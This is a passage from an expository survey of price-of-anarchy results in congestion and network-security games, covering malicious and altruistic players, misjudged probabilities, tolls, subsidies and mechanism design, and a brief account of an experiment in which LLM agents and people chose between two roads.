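The result can differ if the selfish players know how many saboteurs there are but not who they are. Moscibroda and colleagues assume these players are extremely risk-averse, so each minimises its cost under the worst possible placement of the saboteurs.

On the earlier ring of 10,000 computers with $C = 1$ and $L = 4$, where owners tolerate unprotected stretches of up to 2,500, eight evenly spaced protected computers just fail to be an equilibrium. Now suppose everyone knows there is one saboteur. Owners who consider dropping protection fear that the next protected computer is the saboteur's and not really protected, which would make the stretch 3,749, so they keep their protection. Unprotected owners fear a stretch of 2,499, which is within the limit, so they stay unprotected. The arrangement with eight protected computers is now stable, and its social cost is 6,248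 even if one of the eight is the saboteur's. The old equilibrium with four protected computers, which had a social cost of 9,996, is no longer stable.

Fear does not rule out all bad equilibria, though. Arranging the eight apparently protected computers in four adjacent pairs is also an equilibrium and has a cost of 9,992. Each owner in a pair keeps its protection in case its partner is the fake. The cost of the worst equilibrium therefore hardly changes on this ring, and the benefit of fear depends on which equilibrium the players reach.

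For the grid, Dabrowski reports that the price of malice with informed players is at least

$$\frac{\sqrt\pi}{48}\left(1 + \frac{bL}{2s}\right)$$

when $b$ is below $n/(2L)$. Moscibroda and colleagues call the reciprocal of the price of malice the "fear factor", and this bound limits it to $48/\sqrt\pi$, or about 27. The bound comes from dividing a lower bound for games with saboteurs by an upper bound for games without them. It therefore limits how much malice could help in the worst case, but does not prove that malice ever does. In the slides *On the Impact of Malicious Players in Distributed Systems*, Schmid (2007) nevertheless suggests that designers might use the threat of malice to make players cooperate.

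Babaioff, Kleinberg and Papadimitriou (2008), in *Congestion Games with Malicious Players*, object that the two worst cases in the price of malice may come from different instances. They compare equilibria of the same game instead. In their routing model, one malicious player controls a small share $\varepsilon$ of the traffic and tries to delay everyone else. If $D(\varepsilon)$ is the average delay of the other drivers in the worst equilibrium, their price of malice is

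$$\lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{D(\varepsilon) - D(0)}{\varepsilon\, D(0)}.$$

In Braess's network with a link from $v$ to $w$ that takes an hour, ordinary drivers avoid the link and take 1.5 hours. A malicious player who controls a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the traffic sends it over the link because that route uses both congestible roads. This lengthens everyone else's trip by $\varepsilon/2$ hours. The price of malice is $0.5/1.5 = 1/3$, so if 1% of the traffic is malicious, the other drivers' delay rises by about a third of 1%.

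This price can be negative, which Babaioff and colleagues call a windfall of malice. The lake game can illustrate the idea of their three-player example. Three selfish factories dump their waste and pay 6 each. Suppose a factory can also treat its own waste and call in inspectors. This costs it 20 more, costs each of the others 2.5 in lost work, and adds a fine of 5 for any factory caught dumping. No selfish factory would do this, but a malicious one would, since inspection hurts the others more than dumping does. The other two then treat their waste to avoid the fine and pay 5.5 each instead of 6.

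Other work changes what the players know or who designs the network. In *Malicious Bayesian Congestion Games* (2008), each player is malicious with a known probability, and the ratio is that of the worst equilibrium to the optimum of the game without malice. *Individual Security and Network Design with Malicious Nodes* (2018) lets a planner design the network while its members choose their own protection. The planner can remove all the inefficiency of decentralised choice, even when some members are malicious.

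### Caring about friends

*On the Windfall and Price of Friendship* (Meier, Pignolet and colleagues, 2011) studies the inoculation game when players care about their direct neighbours. Each player minimises its own cost plus $F$ times the sum of its neighbours' costs, where $F$ is between 0 and 1. The social cost is still the sum of the players' actual costs. The "windfall of friendship" is the social cost of the worst selfish equilibrium divided by that of the worst equilibrium among friends.

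They proved that the windfall is at least 1 and at most the price of anarchy. Caring about neighbours only adds reasons to buy protection. A player keeps protection that a selfish player would drop only if $F$ times its neighbours' benefit is at least what the player would save by dropping it. Since $F$ is at most 1, dropping it would cost the neighbours at least as much as it saved the player. So if the players in any friendship equilibrium become selfish and drop such protection one at a time, they reach a selfish equilibrium that costs at least as much.

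But more friendship is not always better. In a star of 100 computers with $L = 100$ and $C = 3.25$, each dangerous starting point adds 1 to a computer's expected loss. Protecting only the centre is optimal and is an equilibrium for every $F$, so the price of stability is always 1. The worst equilibrium changes with $F$ as follows.

| $F$ | Unprotected in the worst equilibrium | Social cost | Price of anarchy | Windfall |
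|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The centre and two others | 324.25 | 3.17 | 1 |
| 1/8 | Everyone but the centre | 102.25 | 1 | 3.17 |
| 3/4 | The centre and one other | 322.50 | 3.15 | 1.01 |

In the selfish equilibrium, buying protection would raise the centre's cost by 0.25 but lower the combined cost of its two unprotected friends by 4. With $F = 1/8$, the centre counts their saving as 0.5, so it buys protection. The outer computers can then safely drop theirs, and the players reach the optimum.

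With $F = 3/4$, only one outer computer goes without protection. A second could save 0.25 by going without, but it would add 1 to the centre's expected loss, which it counts as 0.75. Because the other outer computers protect themselves out of concern for the centre, the centre has only one unprotected friend. Protection would leave the centre 1.25 worse off, and it counts its friend's saving of 1 as only 0.75, so it doesn't buy.

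Meier and colleagues found that the windfall never falls as friendship grows stronger if each friend counts for less when a player has more friends. In their simulations, players typically took longer to reach an equilibrium when they cared about one another. Amann and Aly (2026), in *Who Vaccinates When Others Matter?*, found that altruism can improve welfare in a vaccination game where people care about their social circle, but can also lead to more vaccination than is optimal.

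### Caring about everyone

*Bounding the Inefficiency of Altruism Through Social Contribution Games* (2013) uses a common definition of altruism, in which player $i$ minimises

$$(1-\beta)\,C_i(s) + \beta\, C(s).$$

This is the player's own cost plus $\beta$ times everyone else's. The ratios still use the actual social cost, so altruism changes only the set of equilibria.

In *Better Vaccination Strategies for Better People*, Chen, David and Kempe (2010) let an authority choose whom to vaccinate in the inoculation game and then let the chosen players opt out. They proved that the resulting "price of opting out" is at most $1/\beta$. This price depends on what remains of the authority's solution after players opt out, whereas the price of anarchy depends on the worst equilibrium, however players reach it.

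The bound follows from a short calculation if players leave the optimum one at a time. A player who opts out saves at most $C$. It leaves only if $1-\beta$ times this saving exceeds $\beta$ times the rise in social cost, so each departure adds at most $C(1-\beta)/\beta$. The planner has already spent $C$ on each chosen player, so the final cost is at most

$$C(s^*) + \frac{1-\beta}{\beta}\,C(s^*) = \frac{C(s^*)}{\beta}.$$

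With $\beta = 0.1$, opting out can raise the social cost at most tenfold. On the ring with 200 chosen computers, an owner who opted out would lower their own cost by 0.96 and raise the others' total cost by 1.96, so nobody opts out if $\beta$ is above 0.49.

Altruism helps less with the price of anarchy, which Chen, David and Kempe showed can remain of order $n$. Suppose a network has 100 computers, including two centres linked to each other and to all the rest, with $L = 1$ and $C = 2$. If nobody has protection, the social cost is 100. A centre that bought protection alone would pay 1 more and save the other 99 players only 0.99 in total, because the other centre would still spread the virus. Having no protection therefore remains an equilibrium even when $\beta = 1$. Protecting both centres would bring the social cost down to 4.98, so the price of anarchy is about 20 for every $\beta$.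 But once both centres have protection, either would keep it if $\beta$ is above about 0.011, so a little altruism is enough to sustain a recommendation that both buy it. Altruism can also leave a game without any pure equilibrium.

In congestion games with finitely many players, altruism can raise the price of anarchy, as Chen and colleagues showed in their study of altruistic games. Consider the three-player game with a price of anarchy of 5/2. When all three players use their long strategies, a player who switches to its short strategy still has a cost of 5, but the others' total cost rises from 10 to 11. A selfish player is therefore indifferent about switching, while an altruistic one strictly prefers to stay in the bad equilibrium. Altruistic players will keep using the long strategies even if these become slightly more costly.

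*Individual Altruism Cannot Overcome Congestion Effects in a Global Pandemic Game* (2021) describes a game in which people choose among locations. A person at a location with a share $x$ of the population has an isolation cost of $C/x$ and a risk of infection that rises with $x$. The social cost of the worst selfish equilibrium is at most a constant factor above the optimum, but the social cost of altruistic equilibria has no upper bound. The total isolation cost at any occupied location is $x \cdot C/x = C$, regardless of how many people are there. An altruist who joins a location reduces the others' total isolation cost by as much as its own isolation cost, so isolation doesn't affect its choice. Altruists therefore spread out to avoid infecting one another, and each location they occupy adds $C$ to the social cost.

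### Misjudging probabilities

Psychological experiments suggest that people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. A formula by the economist Drazen Prelec represents this by replacing a probability $p$ with

$$w(p) = e^{-(-\ln p)^{\alpha}}, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1.$$

With $\alpha = 0.65$, a risk of 1% feels like 7%, and a risk of 90% feels like 79%. The incentive to invest depends on how much a reduction in risk seems worth. Reducing a risk from 20% to zero feels like a reduction of 26 percentage points, while reducing it from 60% to 40% feels like only 14.

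Ashish Hota and Shreyas Sundaram applied probability weighting to security games with the total-effort, weakest-link and best-shot rules. The effect of weighting is easy to calculate in the earlier example where the probability of loss is $e^{-X}$ and $L = 100$. Players choose their effort using $w(p)$, but the ratios below use the true probabilities for both the equilibrium and the optimum.

Under total effort, the players supply 6.9 units in total instead of 4.6, because the small remaining risk feels larger than it is. The totals are the same under best shot, but one player supplies every unit. The price of anarchy and the price of stability are equal under both rules.

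| Players | Optimal effort | Both ratios, accurate players | Both ratios, $\alpha = 0.65$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.3 | 1.05 | 1.12 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 1.85 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 10.2 | 1.69 |

With ten players, the exaggerated fear almost exactly offsets their neglect of one another. With only two, there is little neglect to offset, so the same error makes them spend too much.

Under the weakest-link rule, any common effort from 0 to 6.9 is now an equilibrium. This range still includes zero effort and the optimum of 4.6, so the price of anarchy stays at 17.8 and the price of stability at 1. But players who settle on the highest equilibrium, as Varian expected them to, now exceed the optimal effort, which raises the cost to 24% above its minimum.

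Misjudgement can also create a good equilibrium. In the total-effort game of Grossklags and colleagues, where safety depends on average protection, suppose that each of ten players can lose 100, full protection costs 15 and there are no backups. Accurate players again buy nothing, so both ratios are 6.7. With $\alpha = 0.65$, full protection by everyone is an equilibrium, because a player who dropped out would face a risk of 10% but perceive it as 18%, and would therefore rather pay 15. The price of stability falls to 1. In another equilibrium, protection averages 6.5%, so the price of anarchy is still 6.3.

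These gains arise because the players would otherwise invest too little. Misjudgement can also shift a fixed budget towards the wrong assets. *BASCPS* (2020) found that this does the most damage when budgets are moderate, and more damage when the defenders' systems are more interdependent. In *Selfish or Malicious*, Abdallah, Woods and Cason extend this work to the price of malice among human defenders of such systems.

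## Taxes, tolls, insurance and the right to opt out

Friendship and misjudged risk sometimes happen to move selfish players towards the optimum. A planner can also move them there by charging each player for the cost that its choice imposes on others. This achieves the optimum when there are very many small drivers, but works less well when there are a few large ones. In security games, the planner also faces players who would rather leave the scheme and benefit from the safety that others pay for.

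### Charging for the harm

On Pigou's narrow road, the marginal external cost is $x$ hours when a share $x$ of the drivers use it. If the city charges a toll equal to that, drivers compare $2x$ hours of delay and toll on the narrow road with 1 hour on the other road. They split evenly, and the price of anarchy falls from $4/3$ to 1. Marginal-cost tolls of $x\,c'(x)$ on every road also bring the price of anarchy to 1 in any network where each driver has a negligible effect on traffic, if total delay on each road is convex.

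Drivers gain nothing from the toll unless they get the revenue back. Those on the narrow road spend half an hour travelling and pay a toll worth another half hour, so everyone's cost is still one hour. The average saving of a quarter of an hour per driver all goes to the toll collector. If the city shares the revenue equally, everyone's cost falls to 0.75 hours. Social cost excludes tolls because they only transfer money between people.

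The matching payment in a security game is a subsidy for protection. In the two-player game where protection stops only direct losses, a player who buys it saves the neighbour $qL$ if the neighbour is protected and $(1-p)qL$ if not. Suppose the planner pays the player exactly that amount. Adding the player's own saving, protection is worth

$$(p+q)L \quad\text{or}\quad (p+q-2pq)L$$

to the player, depending on whether the neighbour has it. The planner wants both players protected when the price is below $(p+q-pq)L$, which lies between these two values. If both should protect, neither gains by dropping out, and if neither should, neither gains by starting. The optimum is therefore always an equilibrium.

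It need not be the only one. With $L = 1000$, $p = 0.1$ and $q = 0.2$, the values are 300 and 260, so both outcomes are stable at prices between 260 and 300. The price of anarchy in that range can still reach $560/520$, or about 1.08.

The planner also may not need to pay players the full external benefit of protection. When protection costs 150, nobody buys it, and the price of anarchy and the price of stability are both 1.87. A subsidy of 50 makes protection by both players an equilibrium, which lowers the price of stability to 1. A subsidy above 70 also removes the equilibrium in which neither player buys protection. The full external benefit is 200, which is more than the protection costs.

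### Tolls for a few large players

If players are charged for all the harm they do, then when one player switches strategy, that player's total cost changes by exactly as much as the social cost. The optimum is then stable, but so is any other outcome that no single switch would improve. In atomic congestion games, these charges can make outcomes much worse.

Marginal-cost tolls can create an equilibrium that costs three times the optimum. This happens in the three-player game with a price of anarchy of $5/2$ if the cost of every $h$ resource is doubled. The total cost is then 9 when all players use their short strategies, which is the optimum, and 27 when all use their long ones. Without tolls, a player in the all-long outcome can reduce its cost from 9 to 8 by switching, and the only pure equilibrium is the optimum. The marginal-cost tolls are $x-1$ on a $g$ resource with $x$ users and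 $2(x-1)$ on an $h$ resource. With these tolls included, a player in the all-long outcome has a cost of 13 whether or not it switches, so that outcome becomes an equilibrium.

In *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games*, Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues (2019) proved that the worst-case price of anarchy under marginal-cost tolls is 3 when costs are affine. They also found the best local tolls, which depend only on the resource's own cost function. A global toll may depend on the whole network and every player's destination.

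| Toll, with affine costs | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|
| Marginal cost | 3.00 |
| None | 2.50 |
| Best local toll that ignores traffic | 2.15 |
| Best local toll that varies with traffic | 2.012 |
| Global toll | 2 |

Tolls can reduce the price of anarchy more when cost functions are steeper. For polynomial cost functions of degree 4, the best local tolls reduce it from about 268 to 55, while marginal-cost tolls raise it to 391. These figures are worst cases over networks of any size. On a fixed network, marginal-cost tolls become optimal as the number of drivers grows, which matches the result for drivers who each have a negligible effect on congestion.

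Local tolls cannot guarantee a price of anarchy below 2.012 because in some games every resource has the same cost function. Each resource then has the same toll function too, so the tolls give players no new reason to prefer one resource to another. Paccagnan and colleagues cite a known game of this kind, in which each player picks one resource and a bad equilibrium remains an equilibrium under any nonnegative local toll.

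Global tolls stop at 2 for a different reason. Paccagnan and Gairing (2021), in *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation*, proved that finding an outcome within a factor smaller than 2 of the optimum is NP-hard for affine costs, even for a planner who controls every player. No toll that a computer can work out quickly is therefore likely to guarantee less. Their factor compares a resource that always has $x$ users with one whose number of users $P$ is random, with a Poisson distribution of mean $x$. If the cost per user equals the number of users, the ratio is

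$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[P^2]}{x^2} = \frac{x^2 + x}{x^2} = 1 + \frac1x,$$

which is largest, at 2, when $x = 1$.

The limit is much lower when congestion adds little to costs. For costs $ax + b$, it is $1 + q$, where $q$ is the largest value of $a/(a+b)$ across all resources. If congestion accounts for at most a tenth of a lone user's cost, suitable tolls can reduce the price of anarchy to about 1.1.

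The remaining bad equilibria may also be easy to disturb, because the indifference that Hill and colleagues found in worst cases persists under linear local tolls, which include the best local tolls.

### Subsidies and insurance in security games

When protection is a strategic complement, a planner may only have to pay some of the players, once. In the earlier example of ten computers, with protection priced at 50, six owners must have it before the other four will buy. If the planner approaches the owners one at a time and pays each just enough to make buying worthwhile, the first needs about 37, the sixth only 9, and the six together about 149. The other four then buy without payment, all ten keep their protection, and the total cost falls from about 8,790 to 500. If protection cost more than 100, owners would drop it as soon as the payments stopped.

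Insurance is harder to use this way. An owner whose insurer repays every loss has no reason to prevent one, a problem economists call moral hazard. The insurer therefore has to check what its clients do and charge less to those who protect themselves. *Resource Pooling for Shared Fate* (Khalili, Zhang and Liu, 2020) mentions earlier work in which an insurer assesses clients' security before setting the contract, which leads them to invest more in it.

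Even with perfect checks, an insurer has no financial reason to reduce claims by its competitors' clients. In the two-player game at a price of 150, if the players have different insurers and the neighbour is protected, a client's protection saves its own insurer 100 in expected claims. The insurer will not offer a discount larger than that, so the client does not buy. An insurer that covered both players would save 300 and could offer a discount of 150. This may explain Hofmann's finding, reported by La, that a monopoly insurer can be more efficient than a competitive market. La also cites work by Ogut and others suggesting that the market may fail altogether, because linked computers can produce many claims at once.

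### Investing in one another

Khalili, Zhang and Liu use neither an insurer nor a regulator. In their model, players may invest in other players' security as well as their own. Each contributor's cost grows with the square of its contribution, so two players who each do half the work pay half as much in total as one who does it all. In Collins's model, players could also pay for a neighbour's protection, but they split a fixed price.

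Suppose that total efforts of $E_1$ and $E_2$ are spent on the systems of players 1 and 2. Player 1 gets a benefit of $E_1 + \tfrac14 E_1E_2$, and player 2 gets $E_2 + \tfrac14 E_1E_2$. Each player's payoff is its benefit minus the sum of the squares of its contributions.

| Outcome | Effort on each system | Net benefit to each player |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium, own system only | 0.57 | 0.33 |
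| Optimum, own system only | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Equilibrium with cross-investment | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Optimum with cross-investment | 2.00 | 1.00 |

Cross-investment raises effort to exactly the old optimal level. Khalili and colleagues proved that this holds generally in their model. Welfare is at least as high as at the old optimum, because the players share the work. But the old optimum is a low benchmark, since sharing also makes a much better outcome possible. The players reach only 43% of that outcome's value, whereas without sharing they were within about 2% of the best they could do. A planner who could enforce contributions would therefore have more to gain with cross-investment than without it.

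The scheme's main attraction is that no player gains by leaving it, even if the others may keep investing in the player who left. This is partly because, in the model, a player who makes no effort gets no benefit from its neighbours' efforts. In a simulation with ten players who could invest only within their own communities, total benefit exceeded the old optimum with up to five communities but not with six or more.

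### Penalties on a large network

La considers a very large random network whose members differ in their number of neighbours and choose how much to invest. Let $\rho$ be the probability that an attack on a typical neighbour succeeds, and suppose that the number of attacks a member can expect from each neighbour is $a\rho^b$. Adding the marginal external cost, as for a road, gives

$$a\rho^b + \rho \cdot ab\rho^{b-1} = (1+b)\,a\rho^b.$$

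Members should therefore act as if attacks from neighbours were $1+b$ times as frequent. La proves that they do so if each pays a penalty of $b$ times its losses from these attacks. With this penalty, the game has only one equilibrium, which is the best outcome for society among those that treat members with the same number of neighbours alike. If $b = 2$, a firm that loses 30 to infections from its neighbours pays a penalty of 60.

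In the model, poor protection raises a member's own losses and the harm it passes on in the same proportion, and so does having more neighbours. The regulator can therefore base fines on the losses members suffer, even though fining victims seems perverse. It then doesn't have to trace each infection to its source, which is the main difficulty with making firms liable for the damage they do to others. The regulator still has to estimate $b$, and on a real network the penalty would be unfair to firms that catch many infections but pass on few.

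### Payments that sum to zero

Parinaz Naghizadeh and Mingyan Liu, in *Closing the Price of Anarchy Gap in the Interdependent Security Game*, gave a scheme that reaches the optimum without knowing the players' costs or using outside money. It assumes that everyone takes part, that each player's effort lowers everyone's risk, and that additional effort has diminishing returns.

Each player proposes an investment plan for the whole group and a list of prices. The scheme adopts the average of the proposed plans, $\hat x$. Player $i$ then pays $l_i \cdot \hat x$, where $l_i$ is the difference between the price lists of the next two players in a fixed circular order. Players also face penalties for proposing a different plan from the next player's, but these are zero in equilibrium. The payments sum to zero whatever the players propose.

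Let $g_i(x)$ be player $i$'s cost from its own investment and its risk under plan $x$. By changing its proposal, the player can move the average to any plan it likes, and by setting its own prices to zero it can avoid the penalty for disagreeing. Since it does not gain by this in equilibrium,

$$g_i(\hat x) + l_i \cdot \hat x \;\le\; g_i(x) + l_i \cdot x \quad\text{for every plan } x.$$

Now add these inequalities over all players. Every price list appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the prices cancel and

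$$\sum_i g_i(\hat x) \;\le\; \sum_i g_i(x).$$

Every equilibrium of the scheme is therefore optimal, and the price of anarchy and the price of stability are both 1. The prices make each player pay for the benefit it gets from others' investments. The paper leaves open how the players would find the equilibrium by exchanging messages.

### Why somebody would rather leave

The premise that everyone takes part turns out to be essential. In *A Tale of Two Mechanisms*, Naghizadeh and Liu proved that no scheme based on taxes and rewards can guarantee all of the following in every security game:

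- The players make the socially optimal investments.
- The organiser does not lose money, so taxes at least cover rewards.
- Each player does at least as well by taking part as by leaving alone.

The argument assumes that after a player leaves, the remaining players choose what is best for their smaller group, and the player who left responds in its own interest. Nobody can stop that player from benefiting from the others' protection, which limits what the organiser can charge a player for staying.

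The star with one centre and nine outer players shows the difficulty. As before, $L = 100$, a unit of effort costs 1, and a player's effort helps only that player and its direct neighbours. At the optimum, the centre supplies 6.91 units and each player's expected loss is 0.10, so the centre's cost before any payment is 7.01.

If the centre left, it would supply only 4.61 units and its cost would be 5.61. It therefore needs a reward of at least 1.40 to stay. If one outer player left, the other nine players would still have the centre supply 6.80 units, and the leaver's expected loss would rise only from 0.100 to 0.111. An outer player will therefore pay at most 0.011, and all nine together at most 0.10. The organiser is short by at least 1.30, however it designs the taxes. (There is another equilibrium after the centre leaves, in which the outer players protect themselves and the centre pays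 almost nothing. It would then demand even more to stay.)

The table compares two schemes. The pivotal mechanism, a standard design, charges each player for the difference that its participation makes to the others.

| | Centre's cost | Each outer player's cost | Organiser's balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scheme, better equilibrium | 5.61 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Payments that sum to zero | 0.79 | 0.791 | 0 |
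| Pivotal mechanism | −1.09 | 0.105 | −8.05 |
| Cost to a player who leaves alone | 5.61 | 0.111 | |

When payments sum to zero, everyone is better off than with no scheme, but every outer player would still prefer to opt out. The pivotal mechanism keeps everyone in but runs a deficit of 8.05.

The scheme could fund itself if a single refusal cancelled it, because each outer player would then face a cost of 0.10 with the scheme and 1.00 without it, and would pay enough to reward the centre. But the threat to cancel is not credible, because after one outer player left, the other nine players would have a joint cost of 7.80 if they carried on and 13.61 if they gave up. Naghizadeh and Liu expect that repeated play could help, since the group could punish a leaver later.

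The theorem rules out guaranteeing all three in every game, but some games allow all three. Leaving is less attractive to a player who would then have to invest heavily by itself, which can happen when players depend more on others' efforts than on their own. In a smooth approximation to the weakest-link rule, the payments that sum to zero also keep everyone in if the group has at most $2(e/2)^\rho$ members, where a larger $\rho$ means a closer approximation. For $\rho = 10$, the limit is 43 members.

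Abdallah, Woods and colleagues found in *TASHAROK* that tax schemes reduce social cost more when defenders misjudge probabilities, but that these defenders pay more tax and the organiser may still lose money.

Real policies differ in which of the three requirements they drop. Fines for unpatched computers, liability rules and La's penalties are compulsory. Subsidies from general taxation leave people free to refuse, but they need outside money. Private insurers must cover their costs and cannot force anyone to buy, so they cannot guarantee the optimum. Cross-investment also leaves players free to refuse and needs no outside money, but it falls short of the best outcome that sharing makes possible. Road tolls face less difficulty than any of these because the city can bar non-paying drivers from the road.

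## What the ratios measure and what they miss

If a toll lowers the price of anarchy to 1.2, every equilibrium of the model has a social cost at most 1.2 times the optimum. Using that figure as a forecast for a real network also requires assuming that the ratio reflects the players' incentives, that they end up in the worst equilibrium, that they optimise exactly, and that real networks resemble the worst case. The bound still holds but is pessimistic if players reach a better equilibrium than the worst, and it may be too low if they never reach an equilibrium.

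### Constants and other people's losses

Suppose two drivers choose between two identical roads, and each road takes as many hours to drive as there are cars on it. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver chooses by coin toss, and their expected total travel time is 3 hours. It would be 2 hours if they took separate roads. Adding or subtracting the same fixed time on both roads does not change the equilibria, but it can greatly change the price of anarchy.

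| Change to both roads | Mixed equilibrium | Optimum | Price of anarchy | Hours lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0.99 hours shorter | 1.02 | 0.02 | 51 | 1 |
| 10 hours longer | 23 | 22 | 1.05 | 1 |

The middle row can exceed the 5/2 bound for affine costs $ax+b$ because $b$ is negative. Piliouras and colleagues argue that ruling out negative $b$ excludes ordinary cases. A machine that takes one second for its first job, and two for each later job because it has to reset, has a cost of $2x - 1$, which is positive and rising for one or more jobs. Curves fitted to data often have negative coefficients too. Pure equilibria can be just as bad as the mixed one here. In one of their games, with two players and four resources, one pure equilibrium costs 2 and another costs $2w$, where $w$ can be any number above 1.

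Travel time has a natural zero, so ratios of travel times are meaningful. If the drivers need 36 seconds each on separate roads and about half an hour each when they toss coins, poor coordination multiplies their travel time by 51. The objection that the ratio depends on the zero point has more force when that point is arbitrary, as on a utility scale, or when an analyst must decide whether to count the ten-hour drive that leads to the fork. Reporting the hours lost alongside the ratio avoids the problem, since adding the same constant to both travel times does not change the hours lost.

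Even with an agreed zero point, incentives do not determine the ratio. In the lake game, suppose a factory's waste cost the other factory 5 instead of 2. Both would still dump, because their incentives would be unchanged, but the ratio would rise from 4/3 to 7/3. Piliouras and colleagues note that an observer of behaviour cannot tell such games apart. The ratio should differ between them, because it is meant to count the harm that players ignore. Estimating a price of anarchy therefore requires data on what players lose as well as what they choose.

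Adding up different people's costs assumes that those costs are comparable. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025) varied this assumption in a model of Zurich with 525 road links and 14,178 trips. Both the ratio without tolls and the toll rate at which the ratio peaked depended on which groups' costs the analysts treated as comparable. Two planners with the same traffic data could therefore disagree about which toll to charge.

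### Do players reach the worst equilibrium?

In the three-player game with a ratio of 5/2, all three players use their long strategies in the bad equilibrium. If players 2 and 3 use their short strategies with probabilities $q_2$ and $q_3$, player 1's long strategy costs $2(q_2 + q_3)$ more than the short one. The two cost the same only if both other players are certain to use their long strategies. The game's potential reaches its maximum of 12 at the bad equilibrium and is 6 at the optimum. Players who gradually shift towards lower-cost strategies reduce the potential, so they move away from the bad equilibrium.

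Piliouras and colleagues proved that the bad equilibria in other standard examples with a ratio of 5/2 are also unstable. Under a broad class of smooth learning rules, players who start from random probabilities reach the bad equilibrium with probability zero.

Hill and colleagues explain why bad equilibria of this kind are so weak. They define the stability margin $S$ as the total amount that players would lose by switching, one at a time, to their optimal strategies, divided by the social cost of the equilibrium. With $d_i$ again standing for what player $i$ pays after switching alone, a smooth game satisfies

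$$(1+S)\,C(s) = \sum_i d_i \le \lambda\,C(s^*) + \mu\,C(s), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{C(s)}{C(s^*)} \le \frac{\lambda}{1-\mu+S}.$$

For affine costs, the limit is 2.5 when $S = 0$, about 2.17 when $S = 0.1$ and 1.43 when $S = 0.5$. These limits come from a formula in earlier work by Seaton and Brown. An equilibrium can reach 2.5 only if the players are indifferent. Hill and colleagues obtained smaller limits for some margins with their linear program, and they conclude that worst cases need fine-tuning and are likely to be rare.

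One could instead average the costs of the equilibria, weighting each by the share of starting points from which players reach it. *Routing Games in the Wild* (2017) cites work by Panageas and Piliouras in which this average is typically much closer to the optimum than the price of anarchy implies. In the game with equilibrium costs of 2 and $2w$, the weighted average is at most twice the optimum for every $w$. But this measure is still a ratio to the optimum, and Piliouras and colleagues show that subtracting constants can make it arbitrarily large too.

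### Learning that never settles

Players who learn may also do worse than any equilibrium. Suppose one unit of traffic divides between two identical roads, each with a delay of $x^p$ hours when it carries $x$ units. The even split is the only equilibrium and is optimal, so the price of anarchy is 1. Each morning, drivers respond to the previous day's delays. If the first road was slower than the second by $\Delta$, the ratio of drivers on the first road to drivers on the second is multiplied by $e^{-a\Delta}$, where a larger $a$ means a stronger reaction.

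Piliouras and colleagues proved that traffic settles near the even split only if $a$ is below $2^{p+1}/p$. Above that threshold, it swings between two lopsided splits. When $a$ is very large, nearly everyone takes the same road each day and needs an hour, whereas an even split would take $(1/2)^p$ hours. With $p = 4$, the even split would take 3.75 minutes, so the social cost approaches 16 times the optimum, although no equilibrium on any network with delays of degree 4 exceeds 2.151 times the optimum.

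The earlier guarantee for players who learn does not apply here, because it assumes that no fixed strategy would have served a player better on average. A driver who stuck to one road would find it almost empty every other day and cut their average travel time by nearly half. The two roads have equal average delays over time, so someone who looked only at those averages might think the drivers were in equilibrium.

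### AI agents and people on two roads

An experiment with AI agents produced similar swings. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 agents choose repeatedly between two identical roads. All the agents ran on the same small GPT model. A road took $20 + 80x$ minutes when a share $x$ of the agents used it, so an even split was both the equilibrium and the optimum, at 60 minutes. The agents saw their own recent travel times and, in some versions, a daily message.

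| Daily message | Average travel time (minutes) |
|---|---|
| None | 96 |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 |
| Which road was less crowded | 64 |
| The same tip, with a warning that others may follow it | 95 |

Almost every agent changed roads each morning when there was no message, but with the warning about 96% stayed on one road, apparently because they expected a rush to the other. At a split of 47 to 3, an agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone, so the split was far from an equilibrium. All ten groups that received the warning were still stuck after 100 rounds.

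Groups of 20 people given the same warning averaged 62 minutes, as they would if each person had chosen a road by coin toss, which is the mixed equilibrium. Some people consistently followed the warning and others consistently went against it, which may have kept the roads balanced. The agents were too alike to split this way, but warning only some of them helped. In groups of 20 agents, travel times averaged 65 minutes when five received the warning and the rest saw yesterday's times, compared with 71 minutes when none received it.

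The result depends on the model. Models from two other companies also shifted towards avoiding the recommended road but did not get stuck. The original model did better with reasoning switched on, while a newer GPT model at its default setting got stuck even without the warning. All the agents had instructions to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged the avoidance. Still, knowing that the price of anarchy was 1 would not have helped predict what these agents did.

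The average can also hide which group does worse. In groups of 15 agents and five people, the overall average was 71 minutes, but the agents averaged 80 and the people 44.

### Routes that are almost the fastest

Drivers rarely know exactly which route is fastest, and many would accept one that is slightly slower. Cheng and Jiang study how much this matters when each driver has a negligible effect on traffic. If ten copies of Pigou's two roads are joined end to end, everyone takes the narrow road each time in equilibrium, and the trip takes ten hours.

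Now divide the drivers into ten equal groups, and have each group take the wide road in a different copy. Every narrow road then carries 90% of the traffic and takes 0.9 hours. Each driver spends

$$9 \times 0.9 + 1 = 9.1 \text{ hours},$$

while the fastest route, narrow roads all the way, takes $10 \times 0.9 = 9$ hours. Everyone is on a route about 1.1% slower than the fastest, yet they arrive 9% sooner than in equilibrium. On a single copy, the same tolerance would save only about 1.1%. Along the chain, each driver makes one small sacrifice and benefits from nine made by others.

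If drivers accept routes that take up to $1+\varepsilon$ times as long as the fastest, and delays are polynomials of degree $d$, the social cost can differ from its equilibrium value by a fraction of about $\sqrt{d\varepsilon}$ in either direction. With $d = 4$ and a tolerance of 1%, that is about 20%. To keep the difference within 1% for affine delays, drivers would have to choose routes that take at most about 0.01% longer than the fastest.

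The risk is smaller on series-parallel networks, which are built by joining roads end to end or side by side and rule out Braess's paradox. There the cost can rise by at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ and fall by about $h\varepsilon$, where $h$ is the number of roads on the longest route. A navigation app could use drivers' tolerance to steer them towards the better patterns. The theorem does not determine whether the cost will rise or fall without such guidance.

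### The ratio on real roads

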